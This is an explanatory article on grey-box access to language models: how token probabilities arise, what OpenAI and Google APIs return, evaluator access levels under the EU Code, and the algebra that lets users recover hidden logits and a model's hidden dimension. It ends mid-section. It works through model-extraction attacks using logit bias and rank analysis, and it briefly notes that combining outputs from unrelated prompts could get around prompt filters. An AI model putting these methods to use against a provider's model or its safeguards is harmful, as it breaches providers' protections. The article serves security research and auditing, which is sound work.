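# Grey-box access to language models: what token probabilities reveal about uncertainty, attribution and attacks

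## Token probabilities and the levels of access to a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Users of chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on these models, normally see only the text that comes out. The company running the model can also inspect the weights (the billions of numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves), the activations (the intermediate values the network computes on its way to an answer) and the probabilities. Grey-box access lies between these two levels and lets an outsider see some internal quantities, most often the probabilities of the words in an answer, but not the weights.

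Researchers use token probabilities to flag answers that are likely to be wrong, to work out which part of a prompt an answer depended on, to test whether a document was in the training data, and to check that a company is serving the model it advertises. Attackers want them too, because a rising probability shows that an attempt is getting closer to working. How useful the probabilities are for any of these purposes depends on which ones the user gets.

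### From text to probabilities

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes the next steps. The first layer of the network turns each token's numerical ID into a vector, a long list of numbers. Tokens that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The vectors then pass through a stack of processing blocks, each of which adjusts them based on the sequence so far.

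The last block outputs a vector called the hidden state. The model multiplies it by a large matrix that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) write this step as **z** = **Wh**, where **h** is the hidden state, **W** is the matrix and **z** is the resulting list of logits. Each token's logit is a raw score that can be any real number, and a higher logit means the token is more likely to come next.

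The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. For token *i* with logit *z*ᵢ, at temperature *T*:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive and preserves the tokens' ranking, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. Many services let the user set the temperature.

Take the prompt "The cat sat on the" and pretend that the vocabulary has only four tokens, with made-up logits:

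| Next token | Logit | Probability, T = 1 | Log-probability, T = 1 | Probability, T = 2 | Log-probability, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 4 | 0.696 | −0.362 | 0.509 | −0.675 |
| chair | 3 | 0.256 | −1.362 | 0.309 | −1.175 |
| train | 1 | 0.035 | −3.362 | 0.114 | −2.175 |
| pear | 0 | 0.013 | −4.362 | 0.069 | −2.675 |

At temperature 1, the denominator is e⁴ + e³ + e¹ + e⁰, or about 78.4, and "mat" has a probability of 54.6/78.4, or about 70%. At temperature 2, every logit is halved before the exponential, so the denominator shrinks to 14.5 and the probability of "mat" falls to 7.4/14.5, or about 51%. The ranking stays the same, but the probability of "pear" rises from about one in 78 to one in 15. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, and as the temperature grows, all four probabilities approach a quarter. Ellis and colleagues query models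 at temperature 2, which they say is the maximum on most current services, to see as many different tokens as possible.

To produce text, the program randomly picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. Given "Who directed Fight Club?", it might pick "David" first, then "Fincher" once "David" is part of the input.

The log-probability columns give the natural logarithm of each probability. Zero means certainty, and more negative values mean less likely tokens. In the temperature-1 column, the gaps between log-probabilities equal the gaps between logits (1, then 2, then 1). Softmax discards only the logits' overall level, so adding 10 to all four logits changes none of the probabilities. Anyone who sees the complete list of log-probabilities therefore knows the logits up to one unknown additive constant.

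### The probability of a whole answer

An answer usually runs to many tokens. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the prompt and all the earlier tokens in place:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is an answer of *L* tokens. The product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. In Keeling and Street's example, a sequence of 50 words, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about 0.000014. Computers can round very small products down to zero, so programs add log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities. The same sequence has a log-probability of −11.16.

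Joint probability falls as an answer gets longer. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a five-token answer has a joint probability of 0.33 and a 50-token answer about 0.000014. The shorter answer is about 23,000 times as probable, but nobody would say it is 23,000 times better. A common remedy is to divide the summed log-probability by the number of tokens. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to catch false answers, lists this as length-normalised scoring. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of this average.

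Averaging, however, can hide uncertainty about the token that matters most. Suppose a 50-token answer contains one date, a single token with probability 0.05, and the other 49 tokens are routine wording at 0.95 each. The average is 0.90 per token, higher than for the sequence above, even though the only token that carries the fact is improbable. Kang and colleagues describe several methods that address this by giving more weight to the tokens that bear on the question.

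### What a service returns

Real vocabularies are far too large for a service to return every probability at every step as a matter of routine. The usual compromise is top-k log-probabilities, meaning those of the *k* most likely next tokens. With k = 2, a user of the four-token model would see "mat" and "chair" and could infer that the remaining tokens share 0.047, but not how they share it. (Confusingly, "top-k" is also the name of a sampling setting that confines the lottery to the *k* most likely tokens. That setting changes what the model writes, whereas top-k output only reports.)

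*Certain but not Probable?* (2025) groups the missing probability into one extra entry, "other", before computing entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. The paper acknowledges that this slightly underestimates the entropy. In the four-token example, the true entropy at temperature 1 is 0.77, and the grouped version gives 0.75. The error grows as more probability falls outside the list, which tends to happen when the model is most uncertain.

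Some services return less than this. Ellis and colleagues assume that the user sees only the log-probability of the token sampled at each step. They describe this as the least that current services provide if they return probabilities at all.

A user also has to know whether the software computes log-probabilities before or after applying temperature. Ellis and colleagues model a service that reports them after temperature. *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text*, a support answer on the forum of vLLM (an open-source program for running models), describes log-probabilities taken from the raw output, before temperature. The answer looks automated, so it is weak evidence about vLLM, but a user still can't assume either convention. At temperature 2, the log-probability of "mat" would be −0.675 if computed after temperature and −0.362 if computed before.

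Logit bias is an input setting that lets a user add a number to the logit of a chosen token before softmax. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) reports that OpenAI at the time allowed biases from −100 to 100 on up to 300 tokens per request. Adding 3 to the logit of "train" in the example raises its log-probability by only 2.49, because the softmax denominator also grows. For this reason, *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) measures a bias by the shift in log-probability after softmax rather than by the number added.

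Meanwhile, the probability of "mat" drops from 0.70 to 0.42, although its logit is unchanged. The size of the drop depends on the original probability of "train", so a user who can bias one token and observe another's probability can work out probabilities that the service doesn't list. According to Ellis and colleagues, major providers have since removed or restricted logit bias, perhaps because of attacks that use this property.

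### Scoring text that the user supplies

Forced scoring gives the probabilities of tokens in text the user has chosen, whereas the log-probabilities returned with an answer describe text the model has just generated. The user sends a prompt together with a continuation, and the model runs over the whole sequence once without generating anything. At each position, the software reads off the probability of the token that actually follows.

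A company can grant either of these permissions without the other. Software for running models already separates them. vLLM's *Sampling Parameters* page lists one setting for the log-probabilities of generated tokens and another for those of the prompt, and NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* page, for its own serving software, lists separate switches for input and output logits.

Repeated sampling is a poor substitute for forced scoring. The 50-word sequence above would turn up about once in 70,000 draws, and a page of a novel would in practice never turn up. Yet a test for training data requires the probability of one particular document. To trace an answer to part of a prompt, a researcher can delete that part and measure how probable the *same* answer remains, even if the model would now write a different one. Many methods described as needing "log-probabilities" need forced scoring, so a service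 that returns log-probabilities only for its own answers is not enough for them.

Top-k output allows a partial workaround if the service accepts a partly written answer. The user looks up the desired next token in the list, appends it to the input, and repeats. This takes one request per token and fails once a desired token falls outside the list.

One experiment shows how the distinction shapes research. *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (2024) compared a model's preferences among descriptions of an object with the predictions of a formal theory of communication. The model generated some of the descriptions and returned their scores with them. The researchers constructed the others using logical rules and had to score them afterwards. They used an open model, Llama 3 8B, and noted that few popular models are open and provide such probabilities.

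*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), a study of reasoning about what people believe about other people's beliefs, used closed models. For Google's LaMDA, PaLM and Flan-PaLM, the researchers could send up to four candidate answers at a time and get the log-probability of each. As a workaround for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they added a logit bias of 100 to every candidate, which made it almost certain that the output would be one of the candidates, and limited the output to one token. An equal bias preserves the ratios between the candidates' probabilities, so they can still be compared. But it also shifts nearly all the probability onto the candidates, so if the reported figures include the bias, they no longer measure how likely the model was to give any of these answers without the bias. As used in the study, the method works only for candidates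 one token long.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Security researchers have long sorted access to software by colour. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, carried the scheme over to AI systems:

- **Black-box** access lets users design inputs, send them to the system and analyse what comes out.
- **Grey-box** access adds a limited view of the inner workings. Their examples are input embeddings (the vectors that stand for the tokens of a prompt), the activations of inner neurons, and sampling probabilities.
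- **White-box** access is full access: weights, activations, gradients (which show how a small change in each weight or input would alter the output) and the ability to fine-tune, meaning to train the model further.

They stress that grey-box access covers a wide range. The most extensive form is what they call de facto white-box access, where an auditor can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy its weights. Access to token probabilities is at the more limited end. In their table of auditing techniques, ordinary grey-box access permits everything black-box access does, plus attacks guided by sampling probabilities. Gradient-based attacks, the study of internal mechanisms and fine-tuning all require at least de facto white-box access. They also name a separate kind, outside-the-box access, which covers documentation, training data, source code and the developer's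 own test results.

Other writers draw the boundaries between access levels differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, borrow these definitions, but their table of methods puts fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access and fine-tuning with a custom training objective under white-box. The difference matters because retraining a model may bring out harmful behaviour that it does not normally show, and an evaluator who can only read log-probabilities has no comparable tool. Ellis and colleagues call their setting black-box, even though the user receives a log-probability with every token. Kang and colleagues use "gray-box" for token probabilities, logits and partial embeddings. A claim that grey-box access is enough for some task is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows what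 the user could see and do. From here on, "grey-box" refers to output probabilities alone unless other access is specified.

### Three meanings of confidence

Writers use "confidence" less consistently than "grey-box". It can mean the probability the model assigns to a token, the probability that an answer is true, or a percentage the model writes in its reply. These three values can differ widely for the same question.

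Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, use a biased coin to distinguish a token's probability from the probability of the event it predicts. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model asked to predict the next toss will be right most often by always answering "heads". A model tuned to give correct answers should therefore put nearly all its probability on that token. The token probability is then close to 1, while the chance that the prediction comes true is 0.6. If asked for the probability of heads instead, a well-informed model writes "60%". Those characters are also tokens with their own probabilities, and a probability of 0.9 on "60" does not mean that the coin lands heads 90% of the time.

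The example rests on an argument about training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers fit the model to the distribution of existing text, and a token probability estimates how such text tends to continue. In later stages, they train the model to follow instructions and reward it for good individual responses, which favours concentrating probability on the best one. In practice, developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the pretrained model, so the probability is not fully concentrated. Wagner and Abend conclude that it is a category error to call it a calibration failure when token probabilities exceed the share of correct answers, because the two were never meant to match. They would prefer models to report probabilities in words or figures, but they grant that such reports are often poorly calibrated today.

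They are persuasive about what a token probability means, but less so about whether to use one. An engineer who wants to flag doubtful answers needs a score that tends to be lower when the answer is wrong, and that score doesn't have to be the probability of anything in the world. Calibration experiments can test whether token probabilities meet this need.

Keeling and Street find a similar gap through philosophical argument. They ask whether a model's token probabilities could reveal its degree of belief in a proposition, if it has beliefs at all, which they consider plausible but unproven. A rule that asks "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and reads off the probability of "Yes" must also add the probabilities of other affirmative answers, such as "yes", "sure" and "absolutely". Some probability goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the rule must then divide that total by the combined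 probability of the yes-words and no-words. This leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude, and there is no evident way to merge 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably" into one figure. Even a rule that could merge them would give different results for "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", because rewording a question shifts the probabilities.

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, treats the same gap as a measurement problem that data might solve. In his clinical example, "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. One prompt gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and an equivalent prompt gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The more probable phrase changes, but the total for the urgent meaning is 0.60 both times. That total still describes only how the model is likely to word its answer.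 Converting it into the probability that the patient's case is urgent requires calibration against cases with a known reference answer, which lowers it to 0.51 in his example. Real rewordings may not preserve the total, so he treats its stability as something to test.

The written percentage is the easiest of the three to get. Kang and colleagues class it as a black-box method, since the user only has to ask. The model samples the percentage like any other text, so it can change between runs, and a model can produce a sensible-looking figure by imitating how careful people write. Dixon reports that in his tests the phrase probabilities did better than the percentages written by the same models. This comparison matters for grey-box access because a user who could get an equally good number by asking would not need the log-probabilities.

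## What API documents and evaluator reports show about access today

Most developers reach a commercial model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send prompts and receive answers. The company running the API can decide separately for each model whether to return log-probabilities with an answer. In October 2026, OpenAI didn't offer them for GPT-6 Astra, which it called its most intelligent model, although some of its other models still returned them. Google seems to have stopped returning them for its Gemini 3 models.

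### OpenAI: up to 20 alternatives, but not with reasoning

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main APIs, listed a setting that returns the log-probability of each token in an answer. A second setting adds up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, compared with a limit of 5 in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023). The page still listed logit bias, with the same range as in 2024, but had no setting for forced scoring.

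On the same page, OpenAI warns that support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much it writes. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, lists settings to remove unless reasoning effort is "none", including temperature and both log-probability settings. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run at "none", so they return no log-probabilities. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can, which implies that developers can get log-probabilities from them by switching reasoning off. Those log-probabilities would describe the model's answers without reasoning, which may be quite different from its answers with reasoning. The guide does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model that appears in the November reference.

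Log-probabilities for reasoned answers would be harder to interpret anyway. The reported probability would depend on the particular chain of reasoning that came before the answer, whereas the model's overall probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x* is a sum over every possible chain *r*:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

Suppose six in ten reasoning chains lead to answer A and four in ten to answer B, and the model then assigns probability 0.99 to whichever answer it reached. The user would see 0.99 either way, although the overall probability of A is about 0.6. The user would have to run the model many times and count the answers to estimate that 0.6, which doesn't require log-probabilities.

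### Where the documents and the user tests disagree

Ellis and colleagues assume that an attacker sees only one log-probability per token. They also claim that most commercial providers now reveal no more than this and no longer let users bias logits. OpenAI's reference page contradicts both parts of that claim, at least for the models that support these settings.

User tests show less consistent access. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one participant tried four models. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives failed. Another participant later reported that GPT-5.4 now worked with 20 alternatives but GPT-5.4 mini did not. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) dates GPT-5.4 mini's release to 17 March 2026, so the later test took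 place on or after that day.

The failed requests returned a generic server error, which suggests a fault. When OpenAI refuses log-probabilities on purpose, the API returns a specific message. Participants quoted two such messages: that the user may not request log-probabilities from this model, and that reasoning models do not support them. The recovery of GPT-5.4 also fits a fault that OpenAI repaired. OpenAI's changelog records no change to log-probabilities between mid-January and 7 August 2026, so developers could not have learned of the failure or the recovery there. Posts like these show what the API did on the day someone tested it, but they are poor evidence of what OpenAI intends to offer.

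The claim by Ellis and colleagues doesn't accurately describe OpenAI's API. It understates what the company documents for some models and overstates what GPT-6 Astra provides, since that model returns no token probabilities. For a while, it did match what users got from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. Ellis and colleagues support the claim in their introduction by citing earlier research papers, but providers can change their settings faster than researchers publish. The assumption is still sensible for studying how much an attacker can learn from very little information, which is their purpose.

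Their point about logit bias may be more accurate than the reference page suggests. The attacks that extracted a model's hidden dimension relied on observing how a bias changes the reported log-probabilities. OpenAI says that it adds the bias before sampling, but doesn't say whether the returned log-probabilities include it. If they don't, a user can still use the bias to steer the output but learns nothing extra from the log-probabilities.

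People who need log-probabilities have relied on older models, which OpenAI is retiring. In another forum thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer said they had used log-probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to judge confidence in answers based on retrieved documents, but had to stop after moving to GPT-5 mini. An early-November copy of OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lists shutdown dates of 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and 1 April 2027 for GPT-5.1.

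### Google: introduced in 2025, apparently withdrawn since

Google has offered log-probabilities less consistently. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user of Google's developer forum got them from a Gemini 1.5 model but hit a daily limit after three requests. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) officially introduced the feature in July 2025 on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for developers. The feature returned the log-probabilities of the chosen token and the top alternatives. The reference pages for LangChain, a third-party programming library, give a range of 1 to 20 alternatives for Google's models.

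Access to log probabilities from Gemini models has been inconsistent. One user reported in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* that, over nearly a year, the feature worked only on Vertex AI, then on the standard Gemini API too, then stopped working again. Another user noted in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer API lacked the older one's log-probability settings.

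The clearest account of the current position is also a forum post. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported that log-probabilities worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the two models in the title, and asked whether this was a bug or a decision. The reply was that Google no longer returns them for "3.X models" and that this is "WAI", presumably "working as intended". The reply seems to come from Google staff, but it is not a published policy and could be out of date by the next release.

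The table is limited to OpenAI and Google. Practice at Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral may differ from both.

| Models | Log-probabilities | Largest k | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, models that support the settings | Yes, for output tokens only | 20 | OpenAI, reference page, November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | – | OpenAI, developer guide, October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Implied, with reasoning off | Not stated | OpenAI, developer guide, October 2026 |
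| GPT-5.1 | Yes | At least 5 | User test, 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 20, after earlier errors | User tests, 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Server error at k = 20 | – | User test, March 2026 or later |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 20, according to LangChain | User report, 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | – | User report and forum reply, 2026 |

### Open-weight models

These limits don't apply to open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware has white-box access to such a model, including forced scoring and the probability of every token in the vocabulary. A user who reaches the same model through another party's API gets only what that party chooses to return.

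Researchers therefore tend to develop probability-based methods on open models and use weaker methods on closed ones. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how models acting as assistants choose their next action, such as which address to send a contract to. They measured how strongly each piece of information in the prompt supported one fixed action, whether or not the model would have chosen it. Each task had eight removable pieces of information, so they scored the action under all 2⁸ = 256 possible prompts, or 115,200 prompts per model across 450 tasks.

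Liao and colleagues did this exactly on open models such as Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they substituted a test in which the model picked from a set of options, and only GPT-4o mini's choices distinguished high-scoring cases from low-scoring ones. Outsiders often cannot check whether a method that works on open models works as well on a closed one.

### What external evaluators receive

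AI companies also let selected outside organisations test closed models for dangerous capabilities before release, and can give these evaluators more access than customers get through public APIs. But according to Charnock and colleagues, companies often restrict evaluators to black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. The evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week for testing.

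Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make such arrangements easier to compare. Each combines access to the model with information about it and time to work. They also match the levels to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that AI companies can sign.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Matching standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
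| AL1 | Queries before release; versions from different stages of training; versions without safety training; written reasoning; the option to switch off safety filters | System prompt, broad outline of the training data, description of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Adds log-probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data and the outputs of safety filters | Adds deployment settings and detailed evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
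| AL3 | Adds logits, activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective and direct access to safety filters | Adds a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

AL1 counts as black-box access, but it includes several things ordinary customers don't get. An evaluator who can question a version of the model without safety training may learn more about what the model could do than one who can see log-probabilities but faces constant refusals.

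The levels also don't quite follow the grey-box and white-box categories. Charnock and colleagues list logits and activations as grey-box access, but don't include them in their grey-box level, AL2, only in AL3. Leaving out logits matters little in practice if an AL2 evaluator receives the complete list of log-probabilities, but AL2 doesn't specify how many to provide.

### What the EU Code requires

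According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. It names three standards that could qualify. "Best practice" means the accepted methods among providers that best assess and reduce serious risks, "the state of the art" goes beyond that to the forefront of research and technology, and "more innovative" methods go further still. A company that meets one of the first two standards may still not comply.

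Under the more concrete provisions, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and evaluators must test whether safeguards work, including under attack. Where it suits the risk and the method, companies must supply material such as the system prompt, training data and past test results. For monitoring after release, they must give external evaluators the model versions with the fewest safety measures, along with the written reasoning.

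Charnock and colleagues place log-probabilities under "the state of the art" because companies have already allowed outsiders to fine-tune models, adjust sampling and view log-probabilities. Their example of the last is a 2023 OpenAI document. Their reading is reasonable, but they acknowledge that the Code leaves room for disagreement. A company that has since removed log-probabilities from its leading public model might argue that industry practice has changed. A regulator could reply that the company can still give log-probabilities to a few evaluators.

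They found no sign in public information as of January 2026 that a company had given external evaluators more than 20 business days, or that such evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model. Private arrangements may allow more time or access.

### The dispute over disclosure

The main argument for giving evaluators log-probabilities is that text samples can miss rare but dangerous responses. Forced scoring would help if the evaluator already knew which response to look for. Charnock and colleagues add that log-probabilities reduce the variance of evaluation results, so evaluators can reach firmer conclusions from fewer samples. This matters most when a company gives evaluators only a week. Charnock and colleagues also argue that governments and the public have more reason to trust a safety claim if independent evaluators could check it properly.

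OpenAI gives no reason in its GPT-6 guide for withholding log-probabilities, and neither does the reply on Google's forum. Ellis and colleagues suspect a reaction to the extraction attacks, as they do for logit bias. A participant in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* guessed, without giving evidence, that OpenAI had already been altering the reported values to hide information about special tokens before it dropped the feature.

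Charnock and colleagues set out the objections a company could raise. Evaluators might leak trade secrets or misuse a version of the model without safeguards. An organisation that works for several developers could accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Someone at the company also has to set up and supervise the access, and staff with the right experience may be busy. The paper proposes remedies including confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire, records of what each evaluator did, and APIs that permit deeper tests while the weights stay on the company's servers.

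With these protections, they consider AL2 "clearly within reach" and unlikely to pose significant security risks. They also warn that grey-box access carries greater risks than black-box access, so their conclusion depends heavily on the protections. Many of the remedies come from other industries. They concede that some of the technical tools, such as secure enclaves (protected computing environments where outsiders can run tests without seeing the underlying data), probably need to become more efficient and less burdensome before companies can rely on them at scale.

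Some forms of AL2 access are riskier than others, however. Fine-tuning can produce a more dangerous model, and the outputs of safety filters can show an attacker how to get past them. Log-probabilities mainly expose details of the architecture. Charnock and colleagues invite companies to choose items from their list, so a company that won't allow fine-tuning could still provide log-probabilities.

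Public access is harder to defend on these grounds. A company can bind a few evaluators by contract and monitor them, but it has much less control over the customers of a public API, any of whom might be a competitor. But if only approved evaluators get log-probabilities, the company chooses who can check its claims, and academics and ordinary developers lose a tool that some were already using.

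## What mathematics says output probabilities reveal

Some of what token probabilities reveal follows from algebra alone and holds for any model that ends in a linear layer followed by softmax, however the developer trained it. The same algebra shows that users cannot answer some questions from outputs, no matter how many queries they send.

### A short hidden state limits a long list of logits

The hidden dimension, *d*, is the number of entries in the hidden state and is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. According to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Meta's LLaMA models have hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The final matrix **W** turns the short list **h** into the long list **z**, so the entries of **z** can't vary independently.

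Suppose the four-token model from the first section has a hidden dimension of 2, and its final matrix has these rows for "mat", "chair", "train" and "pear":

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

"Mat" gets the sum of the two hidden entries, "chair" the first entry, "train" the second, and "pear" always zero. Three prompts might give:

| Prompt | **h** | Logits (mat, chair, train, pear) | Log-probabilities |
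|---|---|---|---|
| "The cat sat on the" | (3, 1) | 4, 3, 1, 0 | −0.362, −1.362, −3.362, −4.362 |
| "She ran to catch the" | (−1, 2) | 1, −1, 2, 0 | −1.440, −3.440, −0.440, −2.440 |
| "For dessert he ate a" | (−2, −3) | −5, −2, −3, 0 | −5.176, −2.176, −3.176, −0.176 |

The third list of logits is the sum of the first two with the signs flipped. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two lists, because the last layer computes each list from only two numbers.

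The same recipe almost works for the log-probabilities. For "mat" it gives 0.362 + 1.440 = 1.802, which is 6.978 more than the true −5.176. The error is the same for the other three tokens. Softmax subtracts a different constant from each prompt's logits, and those constants add at most one direction. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) proves this in general. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) removes the extra direction by subtracting the average of each list of log-probabilities from every entry in it.

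For a real model, if the logit vectors from *n* prompts are the columns of a matrix **Q** and the corresponding hidden states are the columns of **H**, then **Q** = **WH**. The rank of **Q** (the number of linearly independent columns) is at most *d*, and it equals *d* if **W** and **H** both have rank *d*.

This constraint lets a user work out probabilities that the service hides. In the toy model, P(mat) × P(pear) = P(chair) × P(train) for every prompt. A user who sees only the top two tokens for the first prompt can split the remaining 0.047 between "train" and "pear" in the ratio 0.696 to 0.256, which gives 0.035 and 0.013. Finlayson and colleagues do the same on a larger scale. After collecting *d* independent full outputs, they need only about *d* probabilities from any new output to calculate the rest.

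Yang and colleagues called this limit the softmax bottleneck and saw it as a weakness in language models. If the true log-probabilities of a language had a rank above *d* + 1, no model of that kind could match them in every context. They suspected that natural language has a high rank but couldn't prove it. They proposed averaging several softmax distributions to fix the problem. The logarithm of an average isn't linear, so such a model isn't bound by the limit, and the rank of its log-probabilities no longer reveals its hidden dimension.

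Rounding errors make the rank harder to measure because they make every column look slightly independent. The usual tool is singular value decomposition, which measures how far the data extend in each independent direction. These lengths are called singular values, and the estimate of *d* is the number of them before a sharp drop. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy model with *d* = 64 and found a drop of fourteen orders of magnitude after the 64th value. Adding random noise to the logits shrank the drop, but the estimate was still 64 at the highest noise level tested.

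The count reflects how many directions the outputs use, which may differ from the number in the model's design. GPT-2 Small has a hidden dimension of 768, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* measured 757 because the remaining directions were too weak to detect at ordinary precision. A provider could also inflate the count by adding small random components to the last layer.

A user also needs values for more than *d* tokens, and the tokens must be the same for every prompt. With *d* = 4,096, that means about 17 million values. A list of the top 20 tokens contains far too few, and its tokens change from prompt to prompt.

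The low-rank pattern seems to extend beyond single tokens. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built matrices with a row for each prompt and columns for possible continuations, some many tokens long. Low-rank matrices approximated them well in a range of open models. This is an empirical finding that no theorem guarantees. The single-token argument doesn't imply it, and the pattern was absent at the start of training. They used the pattern to generate a coherent continuation of one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated, even nonsensical, prompts. They point out that this could get around a filter that checks prompts for forbidden content.

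### Reading a hidden probability through logit bias

Logit bias can supply the missing values even if the service returns only the most likely token's log-probability. The user sends the same prompt twice, the second time with a bias of −1 on some other token *t*. This bias lowers *t*'s probability, and the top token gains a share of what *t* loses.

Let *N* be the softmax denominator without the bias and *p* the probability of *t*. Token *t* contributes *pN* to the denominator, and the bias shrinks that contribution to *pN*/*e*. The top token's log-probability is *y* before the change and *y′* after it:

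$$y = z_{\text{top}} - \log N, \qquad y' = z_{\text{top}} - \log\left(N - pN + \frac{pN}{e}\right)$$

Subtracting the second from the first cancels both the top token's logit and *N*:

$$y - y' = \log\left(1 + \left(\tfrac{1}{e} - 1\right)p\right) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{e^{\,y-y'} - 1}{\tfrac{1}{e} - 1}$$

If *t* has a probability of 0.10, the expression inside the logarithm is 0.937, and the top token's log-probability rises by about 0.065. In the toy model, a bias of −1 on "train" raises the log-probability of "mat" from −0.362 to −0.340. From those two figures, the formula gives "train" a probability of 0.034, close to the true value of 0.035.

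The small error comes from rounding to three decimals, which matters more for rarer tokens. For small *p*, the shift is about 0.63*p*, so a token with a probability of one in a million moves the top log-probability by 0.0000006. The formula is exact, but a service that rounds its output can hide the shift completely. In tests, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* recovered logits to only 6.1 bits of precision with this method.

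A large positive bias works better if the service returns several log-probabilities. The user adds the bias to *t* so that it appears in the returned list, then compares it with a reference token that has no bias. Subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels the denominator they share. In the first section's example, adding 3 to the logit of "train" gives "train" and "mat" the same log-probability, −0.870. Their difference is 0, and subtracting the bias of 3 gives −3, the gap between their original logits of 1 and 4. With five log-probabilities per request, this method reached 23 bits of precision.

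Both methods fail if the reported log-probabilities leave out the bias, and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* reports that OpenAI made this change after learning of the attack.

The change doesn't fully hide the logits, because the bias still affects the text. At temperature 0, the model always picks the token with the highest logit. The user can raise the bias on "train" until it replaces "mat" in the output, which happens just above 3. This reveals the gap between their logits without any log-probabilities. Each request can halve the range where the gap might lie. A refined version that biases several tokens at once recovered logits to 18 bits, using an average of 3.7 requests per logit. A provider who wants to keep logits secret therefore has to restrict logit bias as well as log-probabilities. Users without logit bias have to wait for each token to turn up in a sample, as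 Ellis and colleagues do, which takes many more requests.

### Different networks, identical outputs

Even perfect knowledge of every logit doesn't determine the numbers inside the model. Take any invertible *d* × *d* matrix **R**, meaning one whose effect another matrix, **R**⁻¹, can undo. Replace the hidden state **h** with **Rh** and the final matrix **W** with **WR**⁻¹. The logits stay the same:

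$$(WR^{-1})(Rh) = W(R^{-1}R)h = Wh$$

In the toy model, one possible choice is:

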